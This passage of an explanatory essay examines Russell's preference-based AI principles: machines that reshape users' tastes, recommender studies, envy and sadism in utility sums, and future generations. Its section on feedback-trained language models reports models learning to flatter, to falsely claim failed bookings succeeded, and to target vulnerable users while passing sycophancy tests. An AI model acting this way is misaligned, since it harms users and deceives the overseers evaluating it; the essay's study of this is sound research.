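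The designers have to decide which θ to use when evaluating each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose, and the table shows how they apply to 100 evenings with Harriet. This assumes that Harriet would rate documentaries 3 if she loved quiz shows. Without Robbie, she would never acquire these new tastes, and an evening would be worth 4 by her present tastes and 3 by the new ones.

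| Objective | What judges the evenings | Documentaries | Quiz shows | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Her tastes today | 500 | 200 | Documentaries |
| Real-time reward | Her tastes each evening | 500 | 830 | Quiz shows |
| Final reward | Her tastes at the end | 500 | 900 | Quiz shows |
| Natural shifts | The tastes she would have had without Robbie | 500 | 200 | Documentaries |
| Constrained real-time | Her tastes each evening, but Robbie may not alter how they develop | 500 | Ruled out | Documentaries |
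| Myopic | Her tastes tonight, for tonight only | 5 | 2 | Documentaries |
| Privileged | Tastes the designers select | 500 or 300 | 200 or 900 | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | All possible tastes, each with a veto | Passes | Fails | Documentaries |

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*: a plan must be at least as good as having no machine according to every θ. Quiz shows fail this test because, by Harriet's present tastes, they bring her 200, and she would get 400 without Robbie. Among the plans that pass, the machine picks a Pareto-optimal one, treating each θ as if it were a separate person.

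Five of the eight objectives select documentaries, which seems right in that case. Suppose instead that Harriet is lonely and shy. By her present tastes, an evening at home is worth 5 and an evening with new people is worth 2. After ten evenings with new people, she would have friends and would rate such evenings 9. Most people would want Robbie to encourage her, but the numbers are the same as before, so the same five objectives select leaving her at home. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by showing that Bob's story can be retold so that the influence seems desirable. The mathematics alone may therefore not determine which influence is acceptable.

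The initial reward objective can lead a machine to keep people as they are. If Bob starts out as a believer and then has doubts, the machine will pull him back. The objective also doesn't remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his present ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he gets −10 a step under his new preferences. The same can happen under a privileged objective if the designers select the preferences he starts with.

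Final reward gives a machine the most freedom to influence people, because their earlier objections don't count. Real-time reward at least counts Harriet's ten bad evenings, but it assumes that the value of an experience is the sum of its moments, which Russell questions. He cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15°C. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman thought their memories had misled them, but Russell replies that people don't have to rank experiences by adding up moments.

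The natural-shifts objective depends on a guess about how preferences would have changed without the machine's influence. If there were a 40 percent chance that Harriet would come to love quiz shows by herself, an evening of quiz shows would be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8 and an evening of documentaries 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. Robbie would then push her until she loved quiz shows. The constrained objective prevents this, but in most of the paper's examples it also prevents the machine from doing anything else.

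Myopic machines can't carry out plans with delayed benefits, and they still have some incentives to influence people. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes users distrust the site later, so a machine that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But they also prove that, in a broad class of simple cases, real-time reward over a long enough horizon always favors influencing a person if the change makes a higher long-run average reward possible. In general, no choice of horizon prevents both clickbait and the quiz shows.

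ParetoUD can be too cautious. Suppose that without Robbie, Harriet would occasionally come across a quiz show, so that an evening would be worth 3.5 by the new tastes instead of 3. Documentaries, worth 3 by those tastes, would then fail the test as well. Robbie would have to do nothing, even though Harriet may never acquire those tastes.

Some training methods already resemble these objectives. Carroll and colleagues liken real-time reward to the way recommenders are trained with reinforcement learning, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Standard RLHF is closer to final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

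The model assumes that the machine knows every θ and how its actions would change θ. This makes the result more troubling for Russell's approach, because his second principle deals with uncertainty about what people want, and Robbie could know everything about both Harriets and still not know which to serve.

### Do recommenders make people predictable?

Russell says something like the quiz-show plan has already happened. Social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximize clicks. In *Human Compatible* he argues that the best way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". People with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to make users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he says more cautiously that the effect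 may be contributing to polarization.

A system that plans ahead can have an incentive to change its users' preferences. In simulations published in 2022, Carroll, Russell and two colleagues found that recommenders trained for long-term engagement shifted the preferences of simulated users. But a system that only predicts the next click doesn't factor in the future benefit of changing anyone. It may still change people by accident, by showing them more and more of what they clicked on, but that is a different mechanism from the one Russell describes.

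*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected for users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more hostility toward the other political side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. This supports Russell's point that clicks are a poor measure of what people want, but the study didn't test whether the algorithm changed what they wanted.

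In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues had automated accounts copy real users' viewing histories. Some accounts then kept copying the user, while others followed only the recommendations. For heavy viewers of partisan videos, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the users' own choices did, which is closer to the opposite of Russell's claim.

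Experiments on attitudes are a more direct test. During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranking algorithm with a newest-first feed for a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* reports that after three months these users had spent less time on the platforms but were not significantly less polarized. However, other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, so the comparison may not reflect the algorithm's usual effect.

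Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to show 1,256 people more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes. Ten days of this changed people's feelings toward the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

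*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, reports the result most relevant to lasting change. In 2023 they assigned about 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on made users' views on several political issues more conservative, but switching it off didn't make them less conservative. One reason was that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Neither switch significantly affected polarization.

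If turning an algorithm off doesn't undo its effects, the 2020 experiment can't rule out that years of ranked feeds had already changed people. Together, the studies provide good evidence that feeds can shift political attitudes slightly, but little evidence that they generally make people extreme. None of them tested whether users became easier to predict, which is Russell's central claim. Researchers could test this by giving people different feeds for several months and then comparing how accurately the same model predicts their clicks. Until someone does, his account works better as a description of a possible incentive than as an explanation of recent political history.

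### Learning to please the people who are easiest to please

The evidence about incentives is clearer for language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before this training, the model already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the ratings.

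The researchers used four kinds of conversation. In one, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the model learned to give it. In another, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly with any view, however extreme. In a third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then got worse.

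The fourth kind involved booking tickets with a tool that failed. Users gave bad ratings when the model told them about the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. Talking them out of it resembles Elster's fable of the fox and the grapes, except that here a machine gives users a reason to stop wanting what they can't have.

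Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users *gameable*, meaning that harmful behavior could win good ratings from them. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage only them. Targeting these users earns a better total rating than encouraging everyone. Suppose there are 1,000 users, and encouraging a harmful habit gains one point from each of the 20 gameable users and loses one from each of the other 980. Encouraging everyone scores −960, while encouraging only the 20 scores +20.

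Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. After training with 2 percent gameable users, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about the model's aims.

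Language models played all the users, and the authors call parts of the setup unrealistic. In one of those parts, users had a good experience after doing the harmful thing. Most of the harm came from exploiting weaknesses users already had rather than from changing their preferences. But the training optimized only one or two turns ahead, so a machine doesn't need a long-term plan to learn manipulation.

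Experiments with real people suggest that sycophantic AI can also change its users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

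Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) report similar results for politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable one and thought it was unbiased.

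Companies that train models on approval, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, therefore reward behavior that both pleases and changes users. But these experiments measured brief conversations, and no study has yet followed real users over months while a model learned from their ratings. Such a study would directly test whether this training gradually makes people easier to please.

### What designers could do

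Russell rejects as impossible a rule that machines must never change anyone's preferences, because any useful robot changes people's experiences, and experiences change preferences. He suggests that machines learn people's *meta-preferences* about what kinds of processes may change their preferences. Harriet might approve of travel, debate or time alone to think, but disapprove of repetition designed to hook her.

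Russell specifies processes of preference change rather than the resulting preferences, because wanting to want something often amounts to wanting it already. If Harriet wishes she craved less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake, and she needs help acting on that preference. He calls a process *preference-neutral* if the person doesn't expect it to change her preferences in a particular direction.

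This would rule out the quiz-show plan and might allow the evenings with new people. But a process that is neutral for Harriet may not be neutral for Robbie. If Robbie can predict that a year in one country would leave her content with very little, and a year in another would make her ambitious, it can choose her preferences by choosing the destination. Designers would have to stop Robbie from using such predictions when making suggestions. Harriet's meta-preferences can change too, so a machine could make her more tolerant of manipulation before manipulating her.

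*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists preference change among the reasons to stop treating preferences as the target. It proposes that machines follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would have to agree on. People already judge human professionals this way. A therapist is allowed to try to change how a client feels about going out, but a television company is not. Such standards distinguish the lonely Harriet from the Harriet who watches quiz shows, which none of the eight objectives could do. However, whoever writes the standards would have to make the hard decisions, and a machine in a new role would start without any standards.

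Changing the training data has had limited success. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75 percent of the data, which improved the model's results on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behavior. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying and instead nudged users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

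Regulators could test systems before release. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019) describes a proposal by Olaf Groth and Nitzberg, the executive director of Russell's center. They proposed trials, like those for new drugs, to measure how a feed algorithm affects people before it reaches billions of them. The results from X suggest that such trials should include people who haven't yet used the algorithm, since switching it off for existing users may reveal little. The trials should also measure harm to small groups, because an average over all users could miss a model that manipulates only 2 percent of them.

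Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People help friends, children and students whose preferences are changing, mostly in acceptable ways and without a theory of which self to serve. But a friend usually has limited influence and no financial interest in the result, while a company can influence millions of people in the same way and profit from it. Even without a commercial motive, people could be tempted to use machines to change preferences deliberately. Russell expects we will want to make everyone more altruistic and less sadistic, proud and envious, perhaps with machines' help, and he recommends "extreme caution."

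## Cruel and envious preferences

Even if machines could safely make people less sadistic and envious, they would first have to serve people as they are. This raises two objections to Russell's principles that are easy to confuse. One is that a machine that learns from bad people will become bad. The other is that some people want others to suffer, and the first principle requires the machine to give people what they want.

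### Learning from bad people

A reader of *Human Compatible* raised the imitation objection in *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People lie, steal and cheat, so it seems a machine that learns from their behavior will learn to do the same. Russell answers that a machine built on his principles won't copy the people it studies, "any more than criminologists become criminals." For example, it learns from the official who takes bribes that he wants his children educated.

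This is a good answer when the bad behavior is a means to something harmless. But a machine can also do harm that it never saw anyone do. In one scene in *Human Compatible*, Harriet has agreed to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her anniversary dinner, so Robbie arranges a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. If Robbie served only the official, it might find him a safer way to collect bribes. But it also has to consider the people who pay them, which stops it from doing so. Russell's answer therefore depends on the first principle covering everyone, as well as on the difference between learning and copying.

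The answer also depends on Robbie distinguishing means from ends, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved it can't do from behavior alone. If Robbie concluded that the official enjoyed taking bribes for its own sake, it would count more bribes as a benefit to him. The answer also doesn't apply to systems that learn by imitation. A language model starts by learning to predict what people write, including their lies and insults, and its developers then have to train it not to repeat them.

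The reader on LessWrong accepted the distinction between behavior and preferences but still thought that the principles didn't deal with evil. Russell agrees that this is a problem. If Harriet enjoys other people's suffering, there is no innocent goal behind her cruelty that Robbie could serve instead. A Robbie that served only her would look for legal or undetectable ways to hurt people, then tell her about their suffering so that she could enjoy it.

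### A model of caring, envy and pride

To see what such preferences do to a machine's calculations, Russell imagines a world with two people, Alice and Bob. He separates each person's *intrinsic well-being*, which covers things like warmth, food and safety, from their feelings about the other's well-being. He admits that people dispute whether the two can be separated so neatly. Alice's utility is then

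U = w_A + C × w_B,

where w_A and w_B are Alice's and Bob's well-being and C is how much Alice cares about Bob. If C is positive, she is willing to give up something to help him. If it is zero, she is completely selfish. If it is negative, she benefits from his suffering even when she gets nothing else out of it, which Russell calls *negative altruism*.

Sadism is probably rare, but Russell thinks that envy and pride are common. He adds a term for each, with E for the strength of Alice's envy and P for the strength of her pride:

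U = w_A + C × w_B − E × (w_B − w_A) + P × (w_A − w_B)

Collecting the terms in w_A and w_B gives

U = (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C − E − P) × w_B.

Suppose Alice cares about Bob a little, with C = 0.1, but has E = 0.3 and P = 0.2. Then

U = 1.5w_A − 0.4w_B.

Alice has some goodwill toward Bob, but her utility rises by 4 whenever his well-being falls by 10. Since each unit of her own well-being adds 1.5 to her utility, she would give up as much as 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.7 units of it to cause his loss. In this sense, envy and pride work the same way as sadism.

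People sometimes pay to make others worse off. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games designed to study this, with names like "money burning" and "joy of destruction". Russell also retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children. He told Sachs he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children.

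### What envy does to the total

Robbie's task is to maximize the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. If Bob cares only about his own well-being, the sum is

1.5w_A − 0.4w_B + w_B = 1.5w_A + 0.6w_B.

Suppose Robbie has a free afternoon and can raise either Alice's well-being by 10 or Bob's by 15. Helping Alice adds 15 to the sum of their utilities and helping Bob adds only 9, so Robbie helps Alice. If Robbie ignored her envy and pride, her utility would be w_A + 0.1w_B and the sum would be w_A + 1.1w_B. Helping Bob would then add 16.5 and helping Alice 10, so Robbie would help Bob. If we take the model's units at face value, Robbie helps Alice because she is envious and Bob isn't.

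Bob's well-being counts for less as more people feel about him as Alice does. With three such neighbors, its weight in the sum is 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2. Robbie would then do best to make Bob worse off, even if nobody got anything from it except satisfaction.

But envy no longer resembles sadism if the feelings are mutual. Suppose Bob is just as envious and proud toward his three neighbors as they are toward him. His own utility now gives his well-being a weight of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and subtracting the neighbors' 1.2 leaves 1.3. He would have the same weight if nobody felt envy or pride and everyone cared a little about everyone else. One person's gain in pride cancels another's loss, so as long as everyone has the same coefficients, Robbie makes the same decisions whether or not it counts these feelings. Sadism doesn't cancel. If all four have C = −0.4 and no envy or pride, everyone's well-being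 has a weight of −0.2, and Robbie would try to make all of them miserable.

Russell calls his formula oversimplified. One simplification is that it applies envy and pride all the time, although people usually feel envy when they are behind and pride when they are ahead. If Alice feels only envy, and only when Bob has more than she does, she wants him brought down to her level and no further, whereas a sadist would want him brought lower still. If envy hurts people in a group more than pride pleases them, counting both would also make Robbie favor equality. With E = 0.3 and P = 0.2, each unit of difference between two people would lower the total by 0.1.

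### Goods that only some people can have

Envy and pride also drive demand for what the economist Fred Hirsch, in 1977, called *positional goods*. Part of their value comes from other people not having them, or having worse ones. Examples include Olympic medals and, to some extent, large houses, prestigious degrees and the right accent. Thorstein Veblen described the social damage done by competition for such goods in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899).

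Suppose two neighbors, Alice and Bob, are each considering a new car that would bring 3 units of pleasure but require overtime work that brings 5 units of displeasure. On its own, the car isn't worth it. But suppose having the better car is also worth 4 to its owner and −4 to the neighbor. If only Alice buys one, she gets 3 − 5 + 4 = 2 and Bob gets −4. If Bob then buys one too, they each get −2. Each does better by buying, whether or not the other buys, but both would be better off if neither did.

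If Alice and Bob each had a robot that served only its owner, the robots would help them into this trap faster. A Robbie that served both would try to get them to agree to keep their old cars. It wouldn't have to disapprove of status-seeking, since the gains and losses in status cancel out. Russell adds that people compare visible things such as possessions, while the overtime behind them is easy to miss. Robbie could help a little by telling Alice how many hours Bob worked for his car.

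### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, thought some preferences should be left out of the sum. In a 1977 paper he defended *preference autonomy*, the principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. He replaced wants that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or passing emotion with what the person would want if well informed and thinking clearly. He also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they survive this correction.

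His reason is that utilitarian morality, as he saw it, rests on goodwill toward other people. Goodwill may oblige me to help you get what you want, but it can't oblige me to help you hurt someone else out of spite. In Harsanyi's view, a spiteful person like Alice still belongs to the moral community, and her wishes for food, friends and a good job count as much as anyone's. He excludes only the hostile part of her personality.

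Russell finds this reasonable and says designers may put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". He also writes that AI researchers should not decide what people's preferences ought to be. These statements are compatible, because Robbie can refuse to help Alice hurt Bob without trying to change how she feels about him. But the designers do have to decide which of her preferences count, and they can't settle that by observing her behavior. Robbie can infer from her behavior that she would give something up to see Bob fail, but not whether this is a reason to make him fail.

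Robbie could learn from people's laws, novels and complaints that most of them disapprove of cruelty. Under the first principle, though, this disapproval is one more preference to add to the sum, not a rule that excludes cruel preferences. It would protect Bob when many people care about him and few hate him, but it would fail when he needs protection most, because a hostile majority outweighs his defenders.

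Excluding envy and pride is also harder than excluding plain sadism. Imagine two versions of Alice. One cares a good deal about Bob but envies him, with C = 0.5, E = 0.2 and no pride. The other cares less and feels no envy, with C = 0.25. Their utilities are

1.2w_A + 0.3w_B and w_A + 0.25w_B.

The first Alice's utility is 1.2 times the second's, so under Russell's formula the two would make exactly the same choices. Without her envy, the first Alice's utility would be w_A + 0.5w_B, which shows twice as much concern for Bob as the second Alice has. Robbie needs to know which Alice it has before it can remove her envy, but if the formula is right, it can't find out from her choices between her own well-being and Bob's. Robbie might do better with real people if their envy fades when they are ahead, or if it listens to what they say.

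Russell also has doubts about ignoring pride and envy. They are so widespread that ignoring them could have large effects, and he suggests that their positive forms, self-respect and admiration for others, may be essential to self-esteem. A runner who trains to win a race wants something that requires the others to lose. If Robbie gave no weight to anything that depends on coming out ahead, it would give her training little weight beyond the value of the exercise. Yet she needn't want the others to suffer, and might be delighted if they all ran their best times and still finished behind her. An exclusion that covers both her ambition and the farmer's pleasure in his neighbor's loss is too broad.

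### Laundering preferences

Other philosophers have looked for a principled way to decide which preferences to exclude. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1986) compares two ways to stop nasty preferences from producing nasty decisions. An *output filter* forbids certain results, which is how most rights work. An *input filter* leaves certain preferences out of the calculation.

An example from the philosopher Bernard Williams shows the difference. A prejudiced majority can't stand knowing that a small minority lives among them. A rule against expelling people would keep the minority in the country, but the majority's dislike would still count when Robbie decided where to build the next clinic. An input filter would exclude the dislike from both decisions. But the filter alone wouldn't protect the minority from losing their land to a reservoir the majority wanted, because wanting water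 isn't malicious.

Goodin hoped to find grounds for laundering people's preferences within those preferences themselves, by looking at the reasons behind them. If Alice envies Bob but wishes she didn't, ignoring her envy respects another of her preferences. This resembles Russell's proposal to learn people's meta-preferences. But the approach gives no grounds for ignoring a sadist's preferences if the sadist is happy to be one.

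Some utilitarians deny that laundering is necessary. The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) examines their arguments in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. J. J. C. Smart argued that sadistic pleasure isn't bad in itself and that we recoil from it because sadists nearly always do harm. R. M. Hare accepted that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh all the victims' suffering, but said that no actual Nazi had such an intense desire. Chang answers, as Harsanyi had, that the desires don't have to be that intense if there are enough Nazis and few enough victims. In the example with Alice, three envious neighbors were enough. Chang adds that prejudice could change the outcome of more ordinary decisions, such as whether to restrict immigration.

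Amartya Sen's objection, which doesn't depend on numbers, compares two ways a government could raise a poor man's utility at a rich man's expense. It could tax the rich man, or it could let the poor man torture him for pleasure. Suppose each man ends up with the same utility either way. A machine that compares only utilities would have no reason to prefer the tax. A utilitarian can reply that the utilities would never match exactly, but most people don't think a difference in utility is the only reason the tax is better.

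The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would count only *personal preferences*, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and exclude *external preferences*, which are about what other people get. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude Black applicants because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. If external preferences counted too, Dworkin argued, a person's chances would depend on how much others like or respect them, as well as on competing demands for the same goods.

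Dworkin called this double counting. If Carol, who isn't applying, wants Alice to get the last place instead of Bob, then counting Carol's wish gives Alice's interest extra weight. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving it out undercounts Carol. Chang agrees that "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, although he accepts the distinction in the end. Dworkin also argued that a utilitarian who believes in weighing everyone equally can't be neutral toward a Nazi's wish for Jews to count for less. But Russell could have Robbie count the Nazi's wish while believing that the Nazi is wrong. This isn't a contradiction, but Robbie would then treat people unequally because others want it to.

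In Russell's formula, Dworkin's rule would set C, E and P to zero, leaving U = w_A. This would remove envy, pride and sadism, but also love. Russell gives the example of a parent who may be happy to have less so that a newborn child has more. A Robbie that followed Dworkin's rule would ignore this preference. It would also ignore people's concern for animals, which is the only reason Russell's machines would take animals into account. Harsanyi's narrower exclusion fits Russell's project better, though its boundary is harder to draw. Harsanyi admitted that he had no satisfactory general theory of which interests are legitimate.

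### Anger, fairness and punishment

The hardest part of drawing that boundary is separating malice from justified anger. Robbie can handle some cases by finding out why someone acted. In one example, an exhausted Harriet slaps a ten-year-old for refusing to do her homework, then immediately regrets the slap. Russell thinks Robbie should usually attribute this to frustration and poor self-control. Robbie may even learn from the anger how much Harriet wants the child to do well at school.

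Resentment can also express a sense of fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob do the same job, but she earns 10 and he earns 20. If we treat pay as well-being, Alice's formula gives her 1.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 7. If both earned 9, it would give her 9.9, so she would prefer that. A colleague with no envy might agree because unequal pay for equal work is unjust. Robbie could tell them apart by seeing how each reacts to the same inequality between two strangers. Harsanyi's exclusion should apply to Alice if she objects only when she is the one earning less, but not to the colleague.

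Punishment is a harder case because the person who wants it does want someone else to suffer. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* distinguishes valuing harm to others for its own sake from punishing norm-breakers as a means to another end. Russell makes a similar distinction. He classes revenge as a form of malice that also helps keep members of a community in line, and suggests that a policy based on deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. Such a policy would weigh the harm to the offender against the benefit to society.

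Suppose a swindler has taken Omar's savings. Five years in prison would deter other swindlers, and a sixth would add no deterrence but would please Omar. On Russell's view, Robbie should ignore that pleasure and recommend five. Many people would say instead that the swindler deserves six and that Omar is right to want this. They may be mistaken, but Omar's wish isn't sadistic, since he doesn't want innocent people to suffer and would drop his demand if he learned that the police had caught the wrong man. A designer who classes his wish with malice has taken a side in the long dispute over whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

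### The right to life

Russell seems to take a side in another such dispute in his exchange with Gardels, where he says a person's right to life trumps a religious belief that requires killing them. Does this follow from his three principles, or does it add something to them?

The best argument that it follows starts with Russell's qualifications. He says "by and large", and he specifies that there is "no other good reason" for the killing. The victim badly wants to live, as does their family, and allowing such killings would frighten everyone else. Russell makes the same point about killing one person to give their organs to five others. Robbie wouldn't need a special rule to learn any of this, because laws against murder are among the clearest evidence of what people want.

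The believer's preference may also depend on a mistake. Suppose he wants you dead only because he thinks God commands it. If God doesn't, killing you won't give him what he really wants, which is to obey God. Robbie could then refuse to help him, for the believer's own sake. But your right to life would depend on Robbie's theology, and if Robbie came to share his belief, it would lose this reason to refuse.

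The case that Russell has added something depends on the words "every time". No finite sum can guarantee that, as the arithmetic with a million believers showed, and far fewer might be enough. Suppose losing one's life counts as −100 for everyone. A believer who would willingly die to carry out the killing shows by his behavior that it is worth at least 100 to him. Two such believers would outweigh the victim, and each additional one would add at least another 100 against the grief and fear of everyone else. The believers' behavior suggests that their belief matters more to them than their lives, and nothing in it suggests the limit that Russell would put on the belief's weight.

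The book supports this second reading. Russell writes that some people will be unhappy when a machine breaks a moral rule they believe in, and that the machine should take this into account, but not as a consequence "of infinite weight". By the same reasoning, the principles support only a strong presumption against the killing, so Russell has to add the guarantee separately.

Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism, envy, resentment and malice, which Russell already accepts, wouldn't provide the guarantee either, because the believer may feel none of these. He may pity you and wish that God had asked for something else. Dworkin's rule would exclude his preference because it is about what happens to you, but the rule would also exclude a parent's love. The simplest addition is an output filter that forbids machines from killing people to satisfy anyone's beliefs. Designers would have to justify the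 filter on moral grounds, since they can't derive it from people's preferences.

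## Future generations and the number of people

Robbie can observe Harriet, Omar and the believer who wants someone killed because they are all alive. But many of the people a powerful machine affects will be born long after it acts. Russell suggests that the "possibly vast number of people not yet born" may be the most important caveat to treating everyone equally. These people raise a different difficulty for each part of his proposal, and the first is whether they count at all.

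### Two readings of "human preferences"

Russell's first principle could cover the preferences that future people will have, or only those of people now alive, including their concern for their descendants. In an interview, Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he described the machine's only objective as whatever "humans want the future to be like". In the book, machines carry out the current preferences of current humans. Both descriptions suggest that only the living count. But Russell also asks in the book how to account for the preferences of people not yet born, which suggests that those preferences might count in their own right.

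The two readings can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a cheap way of generating power leaves waste that will leak in 200 years. Each of the 8 billion people now alive would gain 2 units of well-being, and each of the 10 billion people alive at the time of the leak would lose 5. If future people count equally, the total is

8 billion × 2 − 10 billion × 5 = −34 billion,

so the machine rejects the plan. If only the living count, the leak matters only as much as they mind it. Suppose the average living person would give up 0.5 units to prevent it. The total is then

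8 billion × 2 − 8 billion × 0.5 = +12 billion,

and the machine builds the power stations. It would reject them only if living people, on average, cared enough about the leak to give up their whole benefit.

On this second reading, the machine could ignore a much larger disaster. If the leak harmed 100 billion people instead of 10 billion, but living people were no more upset about it, the total would still be +12 billion.

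A machine that counts everyone equally, including people not yet born, could demand great sacrifices from the living for small improvements to later lives. If 100 billion people are born over the next thousand years, the 8 billion alive today will make up only about 7 percent of the total. Most people would accept some sacrifice for their descendants, but few would accept having so little say over their own lives.

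### People with no behavior to observe

Even if future people count, Robbie can't learn their preferences from their behavior. They have preferences by Russell's test, since someone born in 2200 would refuse poisoned water. But Robbie has to predict that choice from the behavior of past and present people.

This works well for basic needs. A second-century Roman could have predicted that people today would want clean water, but would have found it much harder to predict what we think of gladiators. Robbie has the same problem with people who will live 200 years from now, except that its own actions may help determine what they want.

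Suppose Robbie can preserve a forest or clear it for housing. People who grow up near the forest will each value it at 5 units, while people who have never seen one will value it at 0. If Robbie clears the forest and judges the result by later people's preferences, it will find that nobody misses the forest. When Robbie could get Harriet hooked on quiz shows, designers could at least tell it to respect the tastes she already had, but future people have no tastes yet when Robbie acts.

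In a note to his book, Russell discusses a related case in which people in 2019 might want to build machines that respect their own preferences instead of whatever people come to want in 2099. He compares this to writing a constitution that nobody can amend. He thinks people in 2099 should be able to override the earlier preferences after suitable deliberation, since they and their descendants will have to live with the consequences. That is a good safeguard against locking in the values of 2019, but it would not protect the forest, because people who don't know what they have lost have no reason to override anything.

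### Choices that change who exists

The calculation about the power stations assumed that the same 10 billion people would be alive in 200 years whether or not the machine built the stations. That is almost certainly false. Cheap power would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. If a couple conceives a child even a month later, a different egg and sperm meet and a different child is born. After 200 years, hardly anyone alive would have existed without the power stations.

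Suppose the people who live through the leak have a welfare of 75, and without the power stations, 10 billion *other* people would have had a welfare of 80. Nobody has lost 5 units, because the people at 75 would otherwise never have existed, and their lives are well worth living. Causing the leak seems wrong, but it is hard to name anyone it makes worse off. This is the *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

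A machine that checked whether the plan harmed anyone would therefore approve it. A machine that let each person veto anything worse for them than the alternative would approve it too, because the people at 75 would have no reason to use their veto. Asking future people wouldn't help either. If they are glad to be alive, most would endorse whatever choice led to their existence, and the other 10 billion couldn't object because they would never exist.

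For cases like this, Parfit proposes that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. A machine can follow this rule by comparing welfare levels, regardless of whose they are. The rule gives the right answer about the power stations, but it is based on welfare rather than anyone's preferences, so designers would have to add it to Russell's principles. It doesn't apply when the choice affects how many people will live.

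The Cold Takes blog post *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"* presents a dialogue about that harder case. One speaker wants to respect the wishes of everyone who could exist, including their wish to exist, and accepts that this makes a larger population better. The other doubts that it makes sense to ask what people who don't exist would say. This doubt is serious for Robbie, because merely possible people make no choices and Robbie could imagine endless numbers of them, each with a wish to be born.

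### Total and average welfare

*Population ethics* studies such questions. In *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, Schliesser (2023) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who describes it as evaluating actions that might change who is born, how many people are born and how good their lives will be. MacAskill says early utilitarians discussed the subject only briefly and credits Parfit's 1984 book with the breakthrough.

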